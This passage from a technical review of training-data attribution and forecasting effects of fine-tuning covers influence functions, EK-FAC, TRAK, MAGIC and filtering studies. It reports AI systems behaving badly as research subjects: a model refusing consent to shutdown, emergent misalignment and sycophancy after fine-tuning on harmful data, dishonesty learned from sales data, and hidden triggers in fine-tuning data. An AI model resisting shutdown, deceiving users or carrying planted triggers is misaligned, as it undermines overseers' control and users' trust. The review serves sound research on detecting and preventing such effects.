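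The forecast for the loss on the point 4 fails for another reason. At $\theta = 5$ that loss is 0.5 and its slope is 1, so a weight change of −1.33 gives a predicted fall of 1.33, which is impossible because the loss cannot go below zero. The loss actually ends up unchanged, because 5 and 3 are equally far from 4. It falls to zero as $\theta$ moves from 5 to 4, then climbs back to 0.5 as $\theta$ moves on to 3, and a straight-line estimate misses this turn. Even with the correct weight change of −2, the straight-line estimate would be a fall of 2. Adding the curvature term, $\frac{1}{2}\times 2^2 = 2$, makes the predicted change zero. The forecast of $\theta$ itself had the right direction and two-thirds of the right size, which is another reason to forecast outputs rather than losses when the loss is close to its minimum.

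### What curvature adds

Curvature can change the direction of a forecast as well as its size. If the average loss in the earlier example has a curvature of 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns the example's gradient from $(2, 1)$ into $(0.2, 1)$. The dot products with the three bystanders become −0.8, 0.8 and −1.8. Giving the example more weight therefore raises the loss on the first bystander and lowers it on the second, the reverse of the one-step forecast. It also raises the loss on the third, which the single step left unchanged.

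This happens because the rest of the data holds the first weight in place, which Koh and Liang call "resistance". Training to a new minimum therefore moves mainly the second weight, but a single gradient step doesn't account for resistance. Which formula is better depends on how the model will be trained. An influence function describes the effect of adding examples to the original data and training until the loss converges. Most fine-tunes leave out the original data, so the new loss has no term that keeps the weights near their old values. For a short fine-tune, the simple dot product may be more accurate.

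For large models, practical methods lie between the two. A large model is rarely at an exact minimum, and its Hessian may have no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replace the Hessian with $G + \lambda I$. The matrix $G$, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, approximates the curvature and is never negative in any direction. The damping term $\lambda I$ adds the same amount of curvature in every direction. When $\lambda$ is very large, the result is approximately the dot product divided by $\lambda$.

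Damping also changes what the estimate describes. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that the damped estimate describes a small adjustment that starts from the existing weights and stays near both those weights and the model's existing predictions, rather than retraining from scratch. The paper compares the effect of damping to taking a limited number of gradient steps. The damped estimate is closer to fine-tuning than the original formula was, although ordinary fine-tuning has no term that preserves old predictions.

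### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with a billion weights, the full curvature matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using iterative methods, which only multiply the matrix by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as a gradient, but a large model may need thousands of them for every behavior.

Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters with *EK-FAC*, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. The procedure is:

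1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring any curvature that links different layers.
2. Run the model on sample text, with target tokens drawn from its own predictions. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, record how the inputs vary together in an $M \times M$ table, and how the gradients at the outputs vary together in a $P \times P$ table. The two tables together stand in for the layer's curvature matrix.
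3. Find the main axes of variation (the eigenvectors) of each table, and measure how much the sampled gradients vary along each combination of axes. This is the eigenvalue correction.
4. Take the gradient of the chosen behavior, express it along these axes, divide each entry by the measured variation plus $\lambda$, and convert the result back.
5. Take the dot product of that result with the gradient of each candidate training example.

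For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of about 280 trillion entries with two tables of 16.8 million entries each, plus another 16.8 million measured values. The first three steps run only once per model, and the fourth runs once per behavior.

The last step takes a lot of compute when there are many candidate examples. Computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of it, at least 10 million sequences for most experiments. They also compressed the behaviors' gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once and each training gradient could be reused for all of them. A forecaster with a few thousand fine-tuning examples needs much less compute, about as much as one pass of training on them.

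In one answer they studied, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence they found was a passage of science fiction in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. In a large model, gradients can therefore connect a training text to a behavior even when the two share few words.

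*Random projection* saves money by shortening the gradients. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. Dot products between the short lists approximate those between the full gradients, and longer lists do so more accurately. If the rows of a matrix $\tilde G$ are the shortened training gradients, and $\tilde g_q$ and $\tilde g_z$ are those of the behavior and of one example, the core of the score is

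$$\tilde g_q^{\top}\left(\tilde G^{\top}\tilde G + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\tilde g_z.$$

The matrix to be inverted is now small. TRAK also averages over several models trained on random parts of the data, so the preparation takes a lot of computation. The table shows timings from *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They scored 500 training examples for each test example on a language model with fewer than two million analyzed parameters.

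| Method | Preparation | Time per test example | Rank correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient (iterative) | None | 15 minutes | Reference |
| LiSSA (iterative) | None | 1.25 hours | 0.52 |
| Gradient dot product | None | 5.8 seconds | 0.22 |
| EK-FAC | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds | 0.61 |
| TRAK | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds | 0.01 |

The reference is a solution of the influence formula, so the last column measures agreement with that formula rather than with the results of retraining the model. TRAK's low score therefore does not prove that it would forecast badly.

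*Datamodels* use retraining instead of gradients. A developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, measures the behavior in each, and fits a linear regression to the results:

$$m(S) \approx w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i,$$

where $S$ is the subset and $w_i$ estimates the effect of including example $i$. With the numbers 2, 4 and 9, training on each pair gives means of 3, 5.5 and 6.5. Setting $w_0$ to zero and the other weights to 1, 2 and 4.5 reproduces all three results. But the same weights give 7.5 for the full set, whose mean is 5, so a datamodel can fail on subsets much larger or smaller than those used to fit it.

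A datamodel can forecast any behavior the developer can measure, including a misalignment rate that depends on a judge model, but it requires many training runs. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, the EK-FAC calculations took 190 hours on L40S graphics processors. Training 275 models, almost all of them to check the results, took about 5,700 hours on the faster H100. A developer can reduce the number of runs by estimating the effects of, say, twenty data sources instead of thousands of individual examples.

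### Newer methods and their costs

Much recent work concerns datasets with millions of examples, where even shortened gradients take up a lot of space and loading them can take longer than the arithmetic. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores each layer's shortened gradient as the product of two thin matrices and keeps only the main directions of the curvature matrix. In a test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoRIF took 7 seconds, while LoGra, an earlier projection method, took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. After one pass to store the gradients, a developer can score new behaviors without computing the training gradients again.

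Ignoring most of the weights also reduces computation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) computes influence only for the parameters that make up a chosen mechanism. Running time grew roughly in proportion to model size in tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method suits a forecaster who already knows which part of the network produces the behavior, but it would miss a side effect that arises elsewhere.

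Yu and colleagues improved the scores by changing which gradients they used and which tokens they counted, without a new approximation of the curvature. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, then tried to find the documents the model had learned each fact from. In one test, simple gradient dot products recovered 1% of the correct documents. Using log-odds gradients alone raised this to 35%, while counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, without log-odds gradients, raised it from 1% to 30%. Making both changes raised it to 100%.

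Part of this gain applies only to explaining training that has already happened. After fine-tuning, the model predicts the invented facts with confidence, so the gradients of the ordinary loss on those facts are close to zero. Before fine-tuning, these gradients are still large, and training will use them. To predict the size of a change, a forecaster should therefore keep the ordinary loss for the proposed training examples and use log-odds only for the behavior to be protected. Counting only the top tokens is also risky in a forecast, because training acts on all tokens.

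### From explaining a behavior to forecasting a change

A developer evaluates these formulas at the trained model's weights to explain an existing behavior, and at the base model's weights, using the proposed data, to forecast a planned change.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a sales dataset will make a model less honest. The developer can collect prompts with one honest and one dishonest answer each, and define the score as

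$$m(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{honest answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p_\theta(\text{dishonest answer} \mid \text{prompt}),$$

averaged over the prompts. The next step is to compute the gradient of $m$ and the sum of the gradients of the sales examples, and combine them:

$$\Delta m \approx -\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla m\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(z_i).$$

A result of −0.7 means that the honest answer becomes about half as likely relative to the dishonest one. As a control, the developer repeats the calculation with a harmless dataset. If the developer will mix the new examples into the original training data, the version with inverse curvature is more suitable. To estimate the effect of removing data, the developer can use the influence function with the sign for removal. Bao and colleagues extend the influence function to fine-tuned models, using one curvature matrix for pretraining and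 another for fine-tuning. A developer can then estimate how a pretraining document affects the fine-tuned model's answers.

The combined effect of the examples matters more than the effect of any single one. Grosse and colleagues rarely found a sequence that would change the log-probability of an answer by more than 0.1. But if each of 5,000 examples lowered the log-probability by 0.0002, the total drop would be 1, and the answer's probability would fall by a factor of 2.7.

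Such forecasts depend on four assumptions:

- **The weights move only a little.** In two pairs of models that Bao and colleagues checked, fine-tuning had moved the weights by at most 8% of their original length as a vector. A short move can still change behavior sharply. With the base model as the only checkpoint, the predicted change grows at the same rate from the first step to the last. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment usually became detectable only after the models had learned most of the coding task, which is not a straight-line pattern. Grosse and colleagues likewise expect influence functions to miss large reorganizations of a network during training.
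- **The model is close to a minimum.** Influence functions need this, but TracIn does not. If training stopped early, Bae and colleagues point out, much of the difference after retraining comes from the extra training itself and not from the removed example.
- **The optimizer is known.** The formulas above assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually fine-tune with Adam, which rescales the movement of each weight using its recent gradients. Adam's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate. With the gradient $(2, 1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1, both weights fall by 0.1. The loss on the first two bystanders then stays put, and the loss on the third rises by 0.1. A survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), calls the assumptions behind the ideal form of TracIn, one example per step and plain gradient descent, unrealistic.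 If the forecaster knows the optimizer's settings, the remedy is to replace $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$ with the step the optimizer would really take.
- **The behavior has a differentiable score.** Gradients require a score that changes smoothly with the weights. A judge's verdict on a sampled answer does not, so the developer has to replace it with the probabilities of chosen answers. The forecast is then about those answers, and a model could become dishonest in ways that the developer did not write down.

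A developer can use the training data to look for unlisted behaviors. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) computed a gradient for each of 5,000 instruction examples in a fine-tuned version of Gemma-3 4B, then broke the gradients down into 500 shared directions. The clearest included directions for arithmetic, correcting grammar and answering yes or no. Moving the weights along another direction could raise the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to as much as 94%, or lower it to zero. Before training, a developer could similarly add each candidate direction to the base model and question the resulting model. But many directions may be uninformative, since in 457 of the 500, the examples that shared the direction had gradients with little in common. Rosser also tested mostly matters of format rather than traits such as honesty.

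## How well gradient scores predict what training does

Researchers check gradient methods by changing the training data, training again and comparing the outcome with the prediction. The usual test gives each method a *linear datamodeling score*:

1. For a test question $q$, the method estimates how much each training example $i$ raises or lowers the loss. Call this estimate $s_i$.
2. The researchers choose many random groups of examples to leave out. A typical test on GPT-2, described in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), uses 100 training sets that each keep a random half of the data.
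3. For each omitted group $S$, they predict the change in loss by adding up the estimates: $\hat\Delta_q(S) = -\sum_{i \in S} s_i$.
4. They train a model without each group and measure the actual change, $\Delta_q(S)$.
5. They take the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes across the groups, then average it over the test questions.

Because only the order counts, a method can score 1 and still be wrong about the size of every effect.

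### How noise lowers the score

Differences between seeds lower the score of even a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between repeated runs on the same data, divided by the variance that comes from changing the data. If researchers average $R$ runs for each training set, a true correlation of $\rho$ shrinks to

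$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

The table gives their median values of $\lambda$ for three common tests, and the scores that a perfect method would get according to the formula.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Perfect method, one run per training set | Perfect method, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
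| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

(The formula is for ordinary correlation, but in these tests rank correlation differed from it by at most about 0.02.)

Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from two runs per training set and correct for it, which matches the accuracy of the usual five-run test with between a fifth and half as much training. The test still requires so many models that researchers mostly apply it to small ones. The correction helps to judge a method fairly, but it does not help a developer who will train the final model only once. The one-run column is closer to the accuracy that developer's forecast could reach.

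### Near-exact predictions

Most attribution methods approximate an example's effect from gradients at one or a few checkpoints. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact slope, which is the rate at which the final test loss changes as an example is given more weight in training. It starts from the gradient of the test loss at the final weights and works backward through the whole training run, reloading the saved weights and the batch at each step to calculate this effect for each example. The calculation follows the real optimizer, including Adam, and does not assume that training reached a minimum.

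The tests of MAGIC fix all randomness. The original run and every retrained model share the same starting weights and data order, so any difference between them comes from the omitted examples. In this setting $\lambda$ is zero and a perfect score is possible. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) ran more tests of this kind in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, retraining 300 models for each share of data removed.

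| Model and training | Data removed | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 1% | MAGIC | 0.96 (Ilyas and Engstrom), 0.91 (Chen and colleagues) |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 5% | MAGIC | 0.78 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 1% | Earlier methods | 0.25 |
| GPT-2-style model, 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 story passages | 1% and 5% | MAGIC | 0.995 and 0.996 |
| Gemma-2B, LoRA on instruction data | 1% | MAGIC | 0.97 |
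| Gemma-2B, LoRA on instruction data | 1% | TRAK, EK-FAC | No better than chance |

Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes well, while TRAK and EK-FAC got even the order of magnitude wrong. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because it is still a linear estimate.

Tests of other methods on small language models also gave low scores. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), EK-FAC scored 0.22 on a fine-tuned model with 14 million weights, and the paper's own method reached 0.11 after a wide search for good settings. More accurate curvature calculations raised scores in almost every case tested in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025).

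*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests and offered three reasons: the curvature calculation is inaccurate for large models, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behavior. MAGIC avoids the first two problems. Its high scores suggest that they explain much of the earlier failure, at least when the forecast concerns a loss and the developer removes a small random part of the training data. The scores don't show whether MAGIC would work for a trait such as honesty.

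MAGIC also needs a finished training run, so it suits a developer who has trained a model and wants to know what would have happened without some of the data. For a new dataset, the developer would first have to do a trial run. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and with many standard recipes it does not. Ilyas and Engstrom usually solve this by training for a few hundred steps first, but MAGIC then cannot estimate the effect of the data used in those steps.

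The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training once, and must be repeated for every quantity the developer wants to forecast. Chen and colleagues point out that an average over hundreds of honesty prompts counts as one quantity, since a single backward pass can handle any weighted sum of test losses. Forecasting each prompt separately takes far more compute. Their SPELL method reduces this by sharing a limited number of backward passes among many forecasts. For 500 forecasts on the story model, SPELL scored 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100, while MAGIC scored 0.995 with 500 passes.

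### The OLMo 3 filtering study

When developers remove training data, they usually want to remove the examples that cause a particular behavior. *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (Rosser and Lee, 2026) tested whether attribution methods can find such examples in the chat training data of OLMo 3 7B, an open model.

Rosser and Lee first tried the methods on training data with a known fault, a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on the full mixture caused emergent misalignment, while training on the ordinary chats alone did not. Each method ranked the 12,000 documents by how much they seemed to contribute to the misalignment. Rosser and Lee then removed the top 6,000, retrained, and asked the new model eight questions 100 times each. GPT-4o judged the answers.

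They compared EK-FAC with three methods that do not use weight gradients. The activation method finds documents whose representations shifted during fine-tuning in the same direction as those of prompts that bring out the behavior. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the representations of synthetic answers with and without the behavior. The judge is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, that scores each document.

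| Documents removed | Misaligned answers | Share of the financial advice removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 0% |
| Random half | 13.9% | 50.3% |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 12.2% | 70.8% |
| Top half by activations | 6.1% | 67.6% |
| Top half by probe | 2.7% | 76.4% |
| Top half by language-model judge | 0% | 97.3% |
| All financial advice, using the true labels | 0% | 100% |

EK-FAC's advantage over random removal is 1.8 percentage points, which is about one standard error with 800 answers per model. Accounting for differences between training runs would make the uncertainty larger. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the financial advice than the activation method did, yet left twice as much misalignment. The number of bad documents removed therefore predicted the outcome poorly, perhaps because some documents do much more harm than others.

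For the main experiment, Rosser and Lee built a small version of OLMo 3's chat training. They started from the model as it stood before that stage and trained a rank-64 adapter on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the full dataset. They then chose seven behaviors that had increased:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal on political questions
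- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, Rosser and Lee ranked all the documents with each method. They removed the top 10%, and in a second round the top 25%, then retrained the model and scored it on 100 questions. As a control, they removed the same number of documents at random.

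Targeted filtering clearly affected only refusal, and the probe and the judge worked best. For the other six behaviors, no method reliably beat random removal. A probe seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant. The model's scores on the other behaviors were also close to those from before chat training.

Removing 2,500 documents chosen for their apparent influence did not make the model use the phrase "your feelings are valid" any less. This is especially surprising because only about 50 of the 25,000 documents (0.2%) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training documents, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

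They then trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the seven behaviors still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. The effects on formatting and on validating feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. When they added the documents that the judge or the probe had linked most strongly to refusal, the increase in refusal returned.

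### A ready-made assistant persona

Rosser and Lee favor the explanation that the model already had one or more assistant personas, and that chat training merely brought them out. An earlier stage of OLMo 3's training used 100 billion tokens that included instructions and reasoning traces. Some of these came from Tulu 3, a chat dataset that also supplied part of the later training data. If a persona already combines formatting, political balance and emotional validation, training on any part of its behavior could bring out the rest.

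Other tests support this. Before chat training, only 14.5% of the model's answers were usable as an assistant's. When Rosser and Lee looked only at those, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay," its behavior moved closer to that of the chat-trained model. The difference disappeared for some behaviors but remained clear for formatting, validation of feelings and refusal. Starting with "Okay" did not increase refusal at all. The chat data therefore seems to have taught refusal. It may also have taught validation of feelings, although filtering did not remove that behavior.

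Another possibility is that the model learns these behaviors a little from every document, through signals too subtle for the methods to detect. To separate the two explanations, Rosser and Lee started from an even earlier version of OLMo 3 that had not been trained on the 100 billion tokens. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings, as expected if the persona explanation is right. But the models that scored lower on the behaviors were often also worse assistants, which makes the result hard to interpret.

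If the persona explanation is right, adding up influence estimates for individual documents gives the wrong forecast. For example, if a few thousand chat documents of almost any kind are enough to bring out the persona, removing a quarter of the data would change almost nothing, but adding up equal estimates for every document would predict losing a quarter of the effect. A developer could still correctly forecast that chat training will produce the behavior, even without being able to name documents whose removal would prevent it.

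This small study trained adapters on 1% of the data, and only 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 chat model. Full training on all the data might teach behaviors that this short training run only brought out.

### Deleting examples or rewriting them

In a larger experiment, *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that deleting examples had little predictable effect, but showed that influence rankings can be useful in another way. They studied abstention, a model's willingness to decline a question that has no reliable answer. They trained four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 chat examples and ranked the examples with EK-FAC. The behavior score was the average log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 separate questions.

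From each end of the ranking they took 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data. They called the top group "helpful", because the formula predicted that giving these examples more weight would increase abstention. They called the bottom group "harmful", because it predicted the opposite. Then they retrained each model from the same starting point and with the same data order, after one of three changes:

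- deleting a group
- doubling its weight in the loss
- keeping its questions but replacing the answers, either with abstentions or with eager compliance

Influence functions directly predict the effects of the first two changes, but the predictions failed. The measured effects were unstable, were not reliably larger than those of making the same changes to random examples, and sometimes went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, or using other weights, did not produce a consistent pattern.

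Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

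Rewriting the answers to encourage compliance reduced abstention, and in both directions the effect generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The gains came with some unnecessary abstention. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% or 68%, depending on the group.

The ranking identified questions whose answers matter for abstention. That is different from predicting the effect of the existing answers, because a new answer has a new gradient. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence of the "harmful" examples with abstaining answers, the estimates changed sign. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which answers to check or rewrite first, but should not expect it to predict the effect of deleting them.

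The ranking also partly transferred between models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. In the other three models, rewriting the examples chosen using OLMo2-1B generally worked better than rewriting random ones. A developer might therefore save compute by ranking examples with a small model.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment for refusal of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a test of such requests, deleting the "helpful" group lowered the safety score from 0.841 to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the answers in the "helpful" group to comply lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the same rewriting gave 0.334 for the "helpful" group and 0.346 for random examples, so nearly all of that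 damage came from the rewriting itself rather than the choice of examples. Rewriting answers as refusals also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

### Answer format in the gradients

Gradient scores may also track something other than the behavior the developer has in mind. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the task from the answer format by writing each of five benchmarks in seven formats. The benchmarks covered trivia, reading, math, science and code. Two formats required a binary judgment such as "True" or "False", four required a choice among labeled options, and one required structured text in JSON.

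This produced 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer, leaving out the weights that convert between tokens and representations. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients, so only their directions count. Because gradients within a dataset also differ from one another, the researchers corrected for this noise:

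$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}},$$

where $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average between datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the averages within each. If the average between them is 0.08 and the averages within them are 0.25 and 0.16, the corrected value is 0.4.

Datasets with the same answer format but different tasks had a corrected similarity near 0.4. Datasets with the same questions but different classes of answer format had a similarity near zero, and those that shared neither task nor format averaged a similarity of −0.001. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining through chat training.

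The same preference appears in LESS, Mengzhou Xia and colleagues' 2024 method for choosing fine-tuning data. Given a few examples of a target task, LESS computes the cosine similarity between their gradients and each candidate's gradient at several checkpoints, adds up the results, and keeps the top 5% of candidates. Using cosines prevents a candidate from ranking highly just because its gradient is large.

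Kim and colleagues examined the published LESS selections, each with 13,533 examples from a pool of about 270,000. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, a reasoning test, written-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common, and for TyDiQA, a question-answering test, short answers were 1.9 times as common. The pool contained no data from any of the three benchmarks.

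But format may be what transfers. A gradient describes what a training step will change, and early in fine-tuning that may be mainly the form of the answer. Kim and colleagues accept that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores. They measured gradients and existing selections without retraining, so their findings challenge the idea that LESS finds shared reasoning skills more than they challenge its practical results. Some side effects are also changes of format, as when the nutrition model answered a greeting with a carbohydrate figure.

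Gradient scores can mislead a forecaster when the behavior in question can appear in any format. If a sales dataset teaches deception through short emails but the honesty prompts ask for a letter, the gradients may be almost unrelated. If both use letters, the gradients may align for reasons other than honesty. It is safer to write the honesty prompts in several formats and, for each one, compare an honest and a dishonest answer in the same format. A harmless control dataset should also match the format of the planned training data.

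Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, made a similar comparison in GPT-2-type models. They ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one. To find out which training data mattered, they trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with a particular grammatical construction or fact removed. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact, and how often they did varied with the subject, model size and method. This does not prove the scores were wrong, because an example may be influential for an indirect reason.

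Finding bad data also does not prove that a method can forecast the effect of removing it. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of three models and checked how many of them each method ranked near the top. In Llama 2 7B, harmful examples made up 90% of LESS's top ten but only 43% of its top 100, and under 6% of the top 100 for ordinary influence functions. Examples containing a hidden trigger made up only 12% of LESS's top ten. The researchers did not retrain the models without the examples that the methods found.

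### Measuring influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to reduce the dependence on particular wording by changing the target of the calculation. An ordinary influence function asks how a training example affects the loss on a chosen answer. Concept Influence asks how it affects the model's representation of a trait. The researchers take a direction $v$ in the representations at one layer that corresponds to, say, "evil", and measure how far the representation of a test prompt $x$ points along it:

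$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the representation. The gradient of $f_v(x)$ then takes the place of the gradient of the test loss. The training gradients and the correction for curvature stay the same.

One test answer recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy law in passing. Ordinary influence functions linked it to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence linked it to groups about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression, nearly all of which came from the harmful half of the training data.

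Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken math solutions. Half the examples in each were harmless. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the models' evil and sycophancy scores. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the most influential 10–20% of examples could produce a higher evil score than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, they report evil scores of about 1% with the full dataset and about 10% with a selected part.

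These datasets resemble Rosser and Lee's financial mixture, where a known half of the data causes the problem. Kowal and colleagues also used a real chat dataset, OASST1, in which about 2–3% of the messages are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the English part of OASST1 raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then ranked the examples and trained only on those that seemed safest.

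The best result came from a much simpler method, which measures how far each training example's representation points along the evil direction. Training on the safest 5% by this measure gave the full instruction score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. The difference in evil scores is small, though, and some of it may come from fewer training steps. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10%.

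The simple method, called the vector filter, took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161, not counting the time to prepare the curvature matrix. The filter can also run on the base model before any fine-tuning. But it was less reliable than the gradient methods on the mistaken math solutions, whose content has little in common with questions about evil, and sometimes missed the harmful examples entirely.

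## Predicting from the base model's internal representations

With methods based on representations, the developer only has to record or change the base model's activations while it processes the text or answers some questions. Unlike gradient methods, these methods don't need a backward pass for every training example or a behavior score that changes smoothly with the weights.

### Distance from the training data

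Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave on some unrelated prompts and leaves its answers to others almost unchanged. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, use the base model to predict which prompts will bring out the worst answers:

1. Run the base model on every training prompt and record the representation of the last prompt token at a middle layer.
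2. Average these vectors to find the center of the training data, $\mu$.
3. Run the base model on each test prompt $x$ and record its representation $a(x)$ in the same way.
4. Compute the distance between the two directions:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{a(x)\cdot\mu}{\lVert a(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 when a prompt's representation points the same way as the center, and 1 when the two are at a right angle. The method predicts that the fine-tuned model will give worse answers to prompts with smaller distances.

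Li and colleagues tested this on six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. The test prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Out of 2,000 prompts, they kept the 822 that a small model, told to be evil, answered in a clearly evil way. GPT-5.4 then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

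The average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73 after fine-tuning, but only −0.07 before it. So prompts near the training data did not already tend to get worse answers before fine-tuning.

Averaging accounts for part of this strong correlation. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of up to 20, and correlated the bins instead of the single prompts. Suppose evilness follows distance in a straight line with a correlation of $r$, and the remaining variation is independent noise. Averaging $m$ prompts at a time removes most of the noise but little of the variation in distance, so the correlation between bins is about

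$$r_{\text{bin}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/m}}.$$

With bins of 20, a correlation of −0.23 across single prompts becomes −0.73 across bins. The formula does not give the actual correlation across single prompts, but it could have been that weak, in which case distance would explain only about 5% of the variation. The binned result can help a developer decide what kinds of prompts to test, but it is much less informative about any one prompt.

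Li and colleagues also show the layer with the strongest correlation for each setting, but a forecaster could identify that layer only after training. With about 42 bins, correlations that arise by chance have a standard deviation of about 0.16. If ten layers gave independent results and distance had no real effect, the strongest negative correlation would average about −0.24. Choosing the best layer can therefore exaggerate the correlation but could not alone produce −0.73, and the same pattern appeared across many layers. A forecaster could choose the layer using one fine-tune and keep it for the next.

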